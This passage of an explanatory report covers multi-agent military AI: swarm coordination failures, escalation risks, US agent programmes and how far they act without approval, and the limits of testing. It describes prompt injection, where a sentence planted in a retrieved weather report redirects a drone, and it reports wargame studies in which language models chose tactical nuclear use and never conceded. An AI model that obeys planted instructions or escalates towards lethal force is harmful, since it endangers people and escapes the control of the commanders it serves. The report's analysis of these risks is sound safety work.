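| Coverage | All the machines together | The photographs show every part of the valley |
| Tolerating losses | Every team that could remain | Any 18 of the 20 drones can still cover the valley |
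| Stopping together | The timing of all the machines | All the drones brake within the same second |
| Limits on combined effect | The total across the team | The team's radio emissions stay below a cap |

Staying within an area is simple, because the team stays inside if each drone does. The team can fail the other requirements even when each drone seems to behave correctly, and those requirements can conflict. Suppose two drones fly in line, 20 metres apart, at 10 metres a second. If the leader stops instantly and the follower receives the same order two seconds later, the follower hits the leader.

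In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) simulated a reconnaissance mission with a cap on the team's total radio emissions, because emissions could reveal the team's presence. If the cap is 100 units and each of 12 drones may emit 10, every drone can obey its own limit while the team emits 120. Engineers could lower each limit to 8, but then a drone with urgent pictures to send could not use a silent drone's allowance.

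The rules of the simulated mission also prohibited the team from compiling a complete intelligence file on a protected site. Four machines each collected a different part of it. Each machine's monitor reported no violation, because the rules allowed each part on its own.

### Predicting the group and designing it

In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) looked for a way to animate a flock without scripting each bird's path. He gave each simulated bird three rules: avoid collisions with nearby birds, match their speed and direction, and steer towards the centre of the nearby group. According to SIGGRAPH's teaching summary of the paper, the flock's motion is just the sum of what the individual birds do, though the flock appears to have a central controller.

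Even simple rules can make a group hard to predict. In a version with only a pull and a push, each drone steers towards every other drone with a strength equal to the distance *d* between them in metres, and away from it with a strength of 100/*d*. Two drones settle 10 metres apart, where both strengths are 10.

If a third drone joins the line and the gap between neighbours is *a* metres, the total pull on each end drone is *a* + 2*a* and the total push is 100/*a* + 100/(2*a*). These balance when *a* is about 7.1. If drones must be 8 metres apart to be safe, adding the third makes the line unsafe, even though every drone follows the same rule as before.

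A flock's behaviour also depends on the range at which its drones can detect each other. A flock that divides around a narrow tower can close up again on the far side, because the two halves are still near enough to steer towards each other. If drones detect neighbours only within 50 metres and the flock divides around a hill 200 metres wide, the two halves may never rejoin.

Engineers usually face the reverse problem. They know what the group should do and need rules that produce it. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) contrasts this with an older tradition in which researchers vary the rules of a simulation and see what happens, as with Conway's Game of Life. It concludes that engineers still lack general principles for designing swarms.

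Trying every possible rule is rarely practical. Suppose a simple robot can detect only whether it has a neighbour to the north, south, east or west, which gives 16 situations. If it has five possible moves in each, there are 5^16, or about 150 billion, rules that assign a move to every situation. A computer that simulated a thousand rules every second would need almost five years to try them all.

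### Writing rules, searching for them and learning them

Hand-written rules are the easiest to understand. Engineers can trace a mistake to a particular line and can sometimes prove what the group will do, as with the averaging rule for consensus. But they have to foresee how the rules will interact, and they can easily miss something, as happened with the drones that drew closer together when a third joined them.

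With *optimisation*, engineers write a score for the team's performance and a computer searches for rules that raise it. *Evolution of Combined Arms Tactics in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Teams* (Wilson, King and Peterson, 2021) applies this method to a simple two-dimensional battle game. Some robots had long-range sensors but no weapons, while others had weapons but no sensors. A genetic algorithm began with 100 random teams, had each play ten rounds, kept the ten best and replaced the others with recombined or random teams. After many generations, the robots scouted for one another and used decoys, although nobody had programmed those tactics.

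The result depends on the score, which gave 60% of the weight to winning and 40% to preserving robots and energy. A team that lost half its rounds but kept all its robots and energy would score 0.7, so the search would prefer it to a team that won every round but had almost nothing left, which would score about 0.6. Wilson and his colleagues chose the weights by trial and error and acknowledged that their simulator was not particularly realistic.

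The warehouse researchers used *multi-agent learning* instead. According to Wilson and colleagues, physically identical agents in another experiment learned different roles, with some distracting the opponents while others reached the goal. Learning is useful when engineers can't describe good teamwork in advance. However, each agent has to learn while its teammates' behaviour is also changing, and a shared reward makes it hard to tell which agents contributed. If four drones miss a tenth of the valley, for example, all four receive the same reduced score.

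Optimised and learned rules can also rely on quirks of the simulation, and a neural network is much harder to inspect than a page of instructions. A sensible compromise is to learn the parts that are hard to specify and write the safety rules by hand, as the warehouse researchers did with their filter.

Mixing different kinds of machine in a team complicates the design further. In an earlier experiment by King, teams of observers and trackers spread out better than teams of identical robots but detected less. A tracker could replace another tracker but not an observer. A specialised team can therefore fail after losing only a few members, if none of the others can do their job.

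### Four drones that all obey the rule

Suppose four drones watch a flooded village, and at least two must always stay. Each drone may leave to recharge if it sees at least two others. If the drones check one at a time, the rule works. The first sees three others and leaves, the second sees two and leaves, and the last two each see only one and stay. But if all four check at the same time, each sees three others, so they all leave.

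No drone has broken the rule, and each would pass if tested alone. The rule counts the drones that are present now, but the requirement is about how many will remain once they have all acted. Requiring each drone to see three others before leaving would not help, because they would still all leave together. This can easily happen, because drones that took off together will run low on battery at about the same time.

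One fix is a *reservation* system, in which the drones share two permits and each must hold one to leave, so at most two can go. But the drones must exchange messages to agree on who holds the permits. If the links fail, drones without permits should stay, possibly until their batteries run out.

Another repair is a *random delay*. Each drone waits for a random time of up to *T* seconds, then looks again before it decides. Without the second look, all the drones would still leave, only at different times. Suppose a departure takes *s* seconds to become visible. Two drones always leave. A third leaves by mistake if its wait ends less than *s* seconds after the second drone leaves, because it still counts that drone as present. If the drones choose their delays independently and every moment is equally likely, the chance of this mistake is 1 − (1 − *s*/*T*)^4.

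The designers could also number the drones and let each leave only if it sees at least two others with lower numbers. Drones 1 and 2 then always stay, even if all four check at once. But these two could never recharge unless returning drones took over their numbers, and that handover requires messages that may get lost.

| Repair | Chance that too many leave, if *s* is 1 second | Messages | Main cost |
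|---|---|---|---|
| Two permits | None, if all drones agree on who holds them | Some for every departure | Drones without permits may run out of battery |
| Random delay of up to 1 minute | 6.5% | None | The second departure comes after 24 seconds on average |
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | 0.7% | None | The second departure comes after 4 minutes on average |
| Two keepers | None, if handovers work | Some for every handover | Keepers cannot recharge until others replace them |

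Random delays are suitable when a brief gap does little harm, but permits or keepers are better when a gap would be dangerous. None of these fixes protects the village if a drone crashes after two others have left. If each of two keepers has a 2% chance of failing during a shift, and the failures are independent, coverage drops below two drones in about 4% of shifts. Adding a third keeper reduces this to about 0.1%, but only one drone can then recharge at a time.

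### Faults that machines share

That calculation assumes the failures are independent. Suppose each of 20 machines has a 1% chance of failing during a mission. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, but the chance that all 20 fail is 1 in 10^40. If the only possible fault is in software they all share, the chance of at least one failure is only 1%, but so is the chance that all 20 fail together.

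The average number of failures is 0.2 whether the faults are independent or shared, so a record of failures per machine would not distinguish the two cases. If the mission needs 15 machines, independent faults would leave too few about once in 30 million missions, while the shared fault would do so once in a hundred. Even if the shared fault accounted for only a tenth of each machine's risk, it would still leave too few machines in one mission in a thousand.

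Machines can also share a faulty map, a bad update or a type of sensor that works poorly in glare from the sea. Using two different programs, with ten machines on each, reduces the chance of losing all 20 to one in 10,000, provided the programs do not share a flaw. But the chance of losing at least ten doubles to about 2%. Using two programs therefore helps if ten machines are enough for the job, but hurts if the job needs fifteen.

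*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) points out that every copy of a language model has the same biases, so running one model a thousand times will not reveal them. The paper compares this to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes a steak seem heavier every time it is weighed. A commander who consults five copies of one model therefore does not get five independent opinions.

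### Two forces that react to each other

A group also reacts to its opponent, so its behaviour depends partly on software that its designers have never seen. Suppose two countries patrol a border with drones. Country A's software keeps 20% more drones in the air than it counts on the other side, while country B's keeps 10% fewer than A has. If B starts with 100 drones, A puts up 120 and B then raises its fleet to 108. Each round multiplies B's fleet by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so it doubles in nine rounds.

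If B accepted 20% fewer, the multiplier would be 0.96 and both fleets would shrink. So whether the fleets grow depends on the product of two numbers, and neither country knows the other's. Officials have more than a week to notice before the fleets double if a round takes a day, but only a minute and a half if it takes ten seconds.

The argument for expecting rapid, unintended escalation is similar. Each side delegates quick reactions to machines because it fears that the slower side will lose. The machines then respond to one another faster than people can understand, in combinations that nobody has tested. By the time leaders catch up, they may have real losses to avenge. CNAS (2021) warns that people could lose control over how far a war escalates and over ending it. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre calls the danger a "flash war", by analogy with sudden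 stock market crashes.

### The stock-market analogy

The best-known flash crash happened on 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two American market regulators. An investment firm used an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

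High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The selling program was set to sell about 9% of the trading volume, regardless of who was trading. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, its target was about 900, but if rapid reselling raised the total to 50,000, the target rose to about 4,500, even without any new long-term buyers.

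Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far fewer than the program was trying to sell. So the crash could happen without any of these computers departing from its usual rules. But the exact cause is still in dispute, and investors were already unusually nervous that day.

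An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and were nearly back to their earlier level about 20 minutes later. Scharre worries most that battlefields have no such safeguard. An exchange can stop buyers and sellers at the same moment, but an army can pause only its own machines, not the enemy's.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania argues that a flash war could develop even faster than a flash crash, because war is less orderly than a regulated market. This seems doubtful for robots, which need time to travel and can run out of battery power and ammunition, whereas a trading computer can resell the same contract many times a second. Disorder makes a conflict harder to predict but not necessarily faster. However, a flash war would destroy ships and kill sailors, and that harm can't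 be reversed the way a fall in share prices can.

### A wargame about thinking machines

In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) used a game with human players to explore the problem. In the game, China faced the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where all sides had many autonomous systems. Fukuda describes the moves in an account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation.

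China's AI system sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not understand why, and the blockade failed. China then expanded its campaign and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt its submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew.

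RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems could cause inadvertent escalation. In Fukuda's account, misunderstanding seems at least as important as speed. The Americans could not interpret the lone destroyer, and the Chinese players may have thought that attacking machines was low-risk because nobody died.

RAND considered escalation least likely when people made the decisions and machines faced the danger, as was mostly true of the United States and Japan. It considered escalation most likely when machines made the decisions and people faced the danger, as with China. But the safer arrangement left the initiative to China. These are hypotheses from one wargame, and different players might have produced a different outcome.

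### Wargames between language models

Researchers can run games between language models far more often. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five models played national leaders while another model described the consequences of their actions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar results.

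Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides chose their actions at the same time. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

Small changes to the scenario had large effects. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The simulation also occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme action, and only that player knew it was an accident. These accidents caused both all-out nuclear wars attributed to GPT-5.2, while Gemini started one deliberately.

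*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each round, every agent either attacked or did nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Each of four models played 20 games under each of four conditions, for a total of 320 games.

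| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents, who knew there were ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents, who could exchange messages | 42.5% |

A third agent adds another chance for somebody to attack. If two agents attacking independently started a war in 65% of games, three agents attacking at the same individual rate would start one in about 79%. Much of the increase could therefore come from the extra player, although the agents' written reasoning did shift towards striking first. The effect of messages is more encouraging, because the agents fought less often even though they could break their promises. Chupilkin warns against applying the results directly to states.

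*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice models give rather than how they play. It collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers on nuclear policy from eight models. In scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and actual use in less than 2%. When a model answered the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of these prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Copies of one model that a commander might consult can therefore share a bias and still contradict one another.

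Despite their lower rate of nuclear use, these models may still be unsafe in a long crisis, because small risks accumulate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. At a 2% chance per turn, a given player would use nuclear weapons in about 28% of games of that length. That is still well below the rate Payne found, which suggests that the design of the game matters, though the two studies also used different models and scenarios.

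League and Dawson report more direct evidence from their own game, in which two nuclear-armed countries avoided war even after one received new tactical weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers gave one side the explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms. They suspect that much of the escalation comes from the goals researchers set rather than from a tendency in the models. Chupilkin's ranking of outcomes, which puts a successful surprise attack first, fits this explanation.

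But League and Dawson ran only a few games under each condition. They also let the models describe their own moves instead of choosing from Payne's menu, so they cannot tell which difference mattered. They estimate that a few hundred games with one model could separate the effects of the two differences. Even if their explanation is right, it would not be entirely reassuring, because armies give their planners goals and deadlines.

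An essay in War on the Rocks points out that nobody can check these results against a real nuclear war between states. RAND suggests studying past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly forces or civilians, which would at least provide evidence from real operations. In a more recent interview with Rodriguez, Scharre says he expects AI adoption to be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed. The market analogy is strongest there, because software agents that attack and defend networks can react to one another without waiting for anything physical to move.

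## Software agents and robots in one team

A team that combines software agents with robots has to wait for the robots to move. A drone flying at 15 metres a second takes eleven minutes to reach a bridge ten kilometres away. In that time a software agent can search every report that mentions the bridge, compare several hundred routes and revise its plan many times.

Software agents are also easier to add and replace than robots. An officer with too many reports to read can start fifty copies of a software agent in seconds if there is enough computing power, but cannot copy a drone. Operators can restart a crashed software agent from a saved version, though it may lack whatever it had stored since the last save. When a drone crashes, the team loses a camera and a battery, and a replacement has to fly to the scene. A software agent can work from another continent, but only while its link holds,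 whereas a robot that loses its link is still at the scene and can keep observing.

A mixed team is useful because software can decide where to send scarce drones, and the drones can check whether the databases are right. But software can change its plans faster than a drone can carry them out, which causes problems. Suppose a planning agent reviews its priorities every ten seconds and always sends the drone to the most urgent site. If two sites lie on opposite sides of a valley and new reports keep changing which is slightly more urgent, the drone may fly back and forth until its battery runs out. A better planner would divert the drone only when the gain outweighs the extra flying time.

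### From a commander's sentence to a report

Suppose a commander tells the orchestrator to find out whether the north bridge is passable before a convoy leaves at six. The orchestrator has to turn this into a task that a machine can complete. A camera can show whether the bridge's deck is intact, but not whether the bridge can carry a 30-tonne truck. If the orchestrator replaces "passable" with "intact", the team can complete every later step and still not find out whether the convoy can cross.

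A planning agent then chooses a drone, a route and a time. If local time is two hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time, and the planner interprets "six" as universal time, it will give the drone until eight o'clock local time to arrive, well after the convoy has gone. Similarly, if one program stores the bridge's latitude as 48.30 degrees and another reads the same digits as 48 degrees 30 minutes, the drone will fly 22 kilometres too far north and might photograph a different bridge.

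Suppose instead that the drone reaches the right bridge and photographs it at 04:40. Trees hide part of the deck, so the image software rates the bridge as probably intact. A reporting agent shortens this to "bridge intact". The orchestrator, answering the commander's original question, reports "north bridge passable" at 05:30. The commander cannot tell from this that the photograph is 50 minutes old, that part of the deck was hidden, or that nobody checked the load limit.

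The easiest precaution is for the orchestrator to read the task back to the commander before anything takes off, for example "Photograph the bridge at this point on the map by 05:30 local time, and report visible damage but not the load limit." The commander can then correct a misunderstanding in a few seconds, whereas a correction after take-off may require another flight.

### What American military agents may do without approval

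*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) sets out a general design for military software agents that act by themselves to defend computers and networks. In 2026, the US military began to use agents for planning and for guarding its own systems.

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The project builds on software from Palantir, which already supplies the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, and from Lumbra, a newer company. The announcement states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

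The Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) describes the project's aim more broadly, as support for commanders "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The two descriptions are compatible if agents help with every step and people make the decisions. But an agent that finds forty developments and shows the commander five has already chosen what the commander sees, and the commander may never learn about the other thirty-five. Richard and colleagues argue that even choosing which sources to search gives an agent a share in the decision.

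Agent Network is one of many such systems. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a Pentagon intelligence security official with no direct role in the project described widespread enthusiasm for building agents, but admitted that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

US Army Cyber Command has gone further in letting agents work on live systems. In April it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people who build agents for particular jobs, such as data engineering or analyzing individual computers. By August, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, the command had 17 "agentic mission elements", and its agents were searching the military network every day. The command avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their running costs.

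In October the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts. In DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), he described agents that first operate in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. People check their work, retrain them and gradually let them into the Army's network. The task force has built and trained agents for the team's roles, but these accounts do not show that a complete team of agents is defending the live network.

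Eubank has been clearer about who is responsible for risk than about which actions need approval. He said in August that people were responsible for all risk and that the command had not let any agents take risks on their own behalf. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* also quotes him as saying that humans are "in and on the loop", a phrase that does not specify which actions must wait for permission. He expects to reduce the restrictions gradually, and said in October that none of the agents had strayed.

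The clearest official request for a system that acts without approval is the Army's Project Griffin, which is unrelated to the Ukrainian tactic of the same name. The Army wants a system called IRON that automatically isolates computers or blocks hostile traffic once a threat meets set thresholds, and records every action, according to the text of the call in IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. Administrators must be able to adjust the thresholds, stop pending actions within seconds and undo completed ones, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. Undoing an action has limits, since reconnecting a computer does not deliver the orders its user missed while it was offline.

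The thresholds matter because real attacks are rare. Suppose the sensors raise 10,000 alerts a day, of which ten are real attacks, and IRON judges 99% of both the real and the false alerts correctly. It will isolate about ten computers that are under attack and about 100 that are not. Administrators could raise the threshold for drastic responses and let IRON take minor ones freely, such as temporarily blocking one address.

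IRON is a small pilot for now. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the project, which is worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). The Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, was more cautious than the official call, describing agents that respond together with a human operator and "perhaps in the future, even autonomously".

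| System | What agents may do without approval | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Network | Scan systems and present options | Every decision, including the selection of targets |
| Army Cyber Command's agents | Work within an assigned role; public statements do not list the permitted actions | Responsibility for all risk, and checking and retraining |
| IRON, as the Army requested it | Isolate computers and block traffic above set thresholds | Setting thresholds, stopping pending actions and undoing completed ones |

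All three are for planning or defence, but a separate Army programme called ECHOTRIBBLE is for attack. Documents obtained by Biddle (*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, 2026) describe planned agents that would find and "neutralize" targets in an adversary's computer systems.

### Hand-offs in ordinary language

Older military software exchanges messages in fixed formats, but agents that run on language models often send each other ordinary sentences. This lets an agent report something that no designer foresaw. However, each agent has to interpret what the previous one wrote, and any mistake becomes part of the next agent's input.

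Reports can come to sound more certain as agents pass them on. In the bridge example, "probably intact" became "intact" and then "passable", although nobody had looked at the bridge again. Counting the same evidence twice can also create false confidence. Suppose the commander thinks the bridge is equally likely to be intact or damaged, then receives a report that is four times as likely if the bridge is intact as if it is damaged. The chance that it is intact rises to 80%. If two agents summarise the same photograph and the orchestrator treats their summaries as independent reports of this strength, the odds appear to be 16 to 1, or about 94%.

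Richard and colleagues cite research suggesting that whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. In a simple chain, the last agent sees only the latest summary. If that agent can open the original photograph, it might notice the trees.

A hand-off can also cause an error even when every agent has done its job correctly. In the planning program that Richard and colleagues imagine, the subagents for supply, strike options and intelligence collection can each return a valid plan but assume different timelines and positions for the same forces.

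For example, the supply plan might deliver fuel at 16:00 to units waiting by a river. The strike plan has those units on a ridge by 14:00, which is feasible if they already have fuel. The collection plan sends a drone over the ridge at 15:00 to look at the ground before anyone moves there. Each plan works on its own, so testing the subagents individually would reveal no fault, but together the plans put the units on the ridge two hours before their fuel arrives and one hour before the drone flies over it.

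Staff officers who drew up these plans would probably have noticed the conflict when they talked to one another. Richard and colleagues point out that this check disappears when an orchestrator coordinates the plans instead. Designers can restore much of it by giving all three subagents the same timetable and positions, and by making the orchestrator reopen the other plans whenever one needs to change. For example, if the fuel cannot arrive before 16:00, the strike has to be rescheduled.

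Researchers are still studying how reliably agents can plan together. Carnegie Mellon University is examining this with Aegis-4, a system of four coordinated agents that plan for defensive cyber teams under human oversight.

### Old, inferred and planted information

Agents and people in a mixed team usually work from a shared picture, such as a map of where everything is. Parts of that picture can be out of date without appearing so. If a drone saw a truck 20 minutes ago and the truck can travel at 60 kilometres an hour, it could now be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. A map that refreshes every ten seconds will still show the truck at its old position.

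Correcting the map may not be enough, because other agents may have used the old position in their own summaries and plans. Richard and colleagues note that an agent's memory can hold both the old and corrected versions, with no way to tell which one to use. A correction therefore has to reach everything that depended on the original record, and the team may act on the old version before that happens.

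A shared picture can also mix what a sensor recorded with what software inferred from it. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that maintains a map of ships for a naval group, and an officer who takes over the watch and cannot tell which entries are observations and which are inferences. Suppose a drone detected a ship in harbour at 02:00, and the system infers that it is still there at 06:00 because nobody has reported it leaving. If the system sends drones only to fill gaps in its map, it won't send one to check the harbour, because the inference has already filled that gap.

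Opponents can also plant information. A language model receives both its orders and the documents it retrieves as text, so it may follow an instruction that an opponent has hidden in a document. Checking the document's format doesn't help, because the hidden instruction is ordinary text. In a mixed team this can have physical effects, for example if a planning agent sends a drone to the wrong valley because of a sentence planted in a weather report.

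An opponent who takes over an agent also gains its access to data and the trust of its teammates. According to DefenseScoop, Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, told a conference in August that many vulnerable agents would leave the network more exposed than before. The voting and averaging methods that protect a group of drones from a faulty member are of limited use here, because they need several members to measure the same thing separately, and perhaps only one agent has read a particular document. Asking more copies of the same model to read it may not help, because a sentence hidden in the document can mislead them all.

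### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it involves | Faults it can catch or limit | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured messages | Agents fill in fixed fields for place, time and units | Missing deadlines, ambiguous coordinates | A wrong value in the right field |
| Shared timestamps | Every record carries the time of observation, from synchronised clocks | Old sightings that look current | Changes since the last observation |
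| Recorded provenance | Every claim links to its source and is marked as observed or inferred | Disguised guesses, one report counted twice | A false reading from a genuine sensor |
| Limited permissions | Each agent can use only the data and tools that its job requires | Harm from a hijacked agent | Harmful acts within its permitted role |
| Temporal logic | Software compares each plan with formal rules about order | Missing steps, steps in the wrong order | False information about the scene |

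Structured messages and timestamps are the simplest measures to introduce, and they would have prevented the mistakes about time zones and latitude. They would not have stopped the orchestrator from replacing "passable" with "intact", since both words fit in the same field. Forcing everything into fields also removes some of the flexibility that made language models attractive. A sensible compromise is to put places, times and quantities in fields and leave room for a comment that agents may read but not treat as an order.

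Provenance does more to stop errors from gaining authority, because the commander can trace "passable" back to one photograph taken at 04:40. But agents have to record the source when they create each item, and Richard and colleagues find that they rarely do. Limited permissions matter most when an opponent is involved. If the agent that reads outside documents can't give orders to robots, an instruction hidden in a document has to get past at least one more agent before a robot acts on it.

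### Language models constrained by temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order of events. In the version that Chen and colleagues used for their human-swarm study, a typical rule has the form

□(observed → ◇response)

The square means "at all times" and the diamond means "now or at some later time". The rule could therefore require that whenever a robot sees an injured person, a rescue eventually follows. Other rules can forbid one task until another is complete, for example by delaying work on a small fire until the robots have rescued the casualties.

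Software converts the rules into an *automaton*, a map of the stages a mission can be in and the steps between them. A plan is acceptable if its steps follow the map to a stage that counts as finished. The map has no route for a plan that treats the small fire too early, so the software rejects that plan however persuasive the language model's explanation is. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a rescue an hour late would still satisfy the first rule, and deadlines need a separate check.

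Chen and colleagues divided the work accordingly. The automaton determined which orders of tasks were allowed. A language model broke each task into smaller steps, using a library of earlier plans, and a conventional optimisation program assigned the steps to robots and scheduled them. People could correct the results at each stage. Defense One quotes Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, as arguing that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each fragment of text and so must fail at sufficiently complex tasks. This division of work partly answers his objection, because an agent can avoid much of that limit by leaving the hard calculations to an ordinary program.

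The researchers first tested the system in a simulated chemical plant with 40 robots: helicopters, smaller drones, and legged, tracked and wheeled machines. In one 11-minute mission, the team handled 41 tasks, which the software divided into 155 steps. A gas fire required a metal mesh, but a drone searched for two minutes without finding one. The system switched to water, a drone found some in 35 seconds, and a ground robot fetched and sprayed it in another 30. In another case, the software detected a nearer water source and redirected a robot already on its way, which cut the job from 40 seconds to 23.

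In a harder test against other planners, the system completed 96% of tasks, while the best alternative completed 76%. It finished an average of 72.6 tasks, and the next-best planner finished 31.3. In a separate test of its components, the full version completed an average of 97.6 tasks, compared with 47.3 without the library of plans and 57.4 without human checks. The full version took about 15 seconds to produce a plan, while each reduced version took less than five. The extra ten seconds were well worth it, because a poor plan wastes robots' time, which is harder to replace. The test did not include a version without temporal logic, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the logic.

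Eighteen volunteers, 15 of them without relevant expertise, then planned missions with and without the system. The system cut the non-experts' planning time from 101 seconds to 48 and raised the average quality score for plans from 7.9 to 9.0. The abstract also claims a 49% fall in "physiological stress", but in the results that figure is the fall in workload ratings from a questionnaire. The paper reports an 11.2% reduction in stress, based on heart rate and skin response.

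The system still needed a lot of attention, although the abstract describes the operator's involvement as "sparse". In the simulated mission, one operator used the interface 140 times in 11 minutes, or about once every five seconds.

A trial with real robots used two drones, four ground vehicles and two legged robots in a model plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. Three operators supervised them with tablets. The robots completed all eight tasks in ten minutes, including rescuing three casualties and sealing a leaking tank. Planning took about 22 seconds on average and carrying out a task took 82.5 seconds, so most of the time went on the robots' execution of tasks, even with a language model and a person involved.

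The trial took place under favourable conditions, with a motion-capture system to help the robots locate themselves and a local wireless network connecting everything. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes continuous, perfect communication and robots that reliably carry out the steps they receive. They suggest that if links break, robots could meet at agreed places and times to exchange data. The planner would then know how long it might have to wait for updates, but it would rely on old information between meetings. The trial also did not include an opponent who planted false information. Temporal logic could not have detected such information, because a rescue plan can obey every rule and still send a robot to a casualty who does not exist.

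## What testing and proof can show about a team

A test in which eight robots finish eight tasks in one hall, on a good network, shows that the team can do so under those conditions. An army that buys the team needs to know how it will behave elsewhere, with other operators and with an enemy interfering. Engineers set out their reasons for confidence in an *assurance case*, which consists of claims about the system, evidence for those claims, and an argument connecting the two.

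Suppose the claim is that six drones will find anyone lying in the open in a flooded village within an hour. The evidence is that they found every heated dummy in 40 trials on a training range. The argument must include a reason to expect that results with dummies on the range will hold for people in the village. It may fail, because a thermal camera picks out a heated dummy on dry grass more easily than a person in soaked clothes, and more trials on the same range would not address that difference.

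Richard and colleagues worry most about cases in which the claims are clear and the evidence is plentiful, but nobody has examined whether the evidence supports the claims. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" for Agent Network, and the researchers asked how much confidence such testing could justify.

### What established tests take for granted

One paper screened 26 documents on testing military AI and autonomous systems and extracted 240 practices, such as test methods, metrics and required procedures. It identified eight assumptions, in four groups, that these practices make about the system under test, and argues that agents weaken all eight.

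| Group | What established tests assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | Agents invent new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to read |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | New tools and subagents join after certification |
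| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one steady process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder their priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts support conclusions about the whole | Each agent works on whatever another agent happens to write |
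| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Agents act quickly, change over time and delegate to one another |

Testers save a great deal of work by sorting behaviour into classes and testing one example from each, but they can miss a dangerous case if a class is too broad. Suppose a planning agent proposes two changes. One moves a repair unit between two depots, and the other moves the unit that protects the main force, an hour before that force sets out. A tester who classes both as "unit reassigned" and samples one may examine only the harmless change.

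The study covers public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, so it provides little information about testing elsewhere, and secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The researchers also interviewed about a dozen experts, whom they chose through personal contacts. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without running experiments. The study therefore shows that there is no justification for applying the published methods to agents, but it does not show that any particular system is unsafe.

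### Why tests of the parts do not add up

*Composability* means that tests of the parts support conclusions about the assembled system. A drone's battery and radio are fairly composable because a written specification fixes the voltage between them. Engineers can test each part against the specification and then concentrate on the connection. Two language-model agents have no such specification because they exchange ordinary sentences, and one agent may send sentences unlike any the other was tested on.

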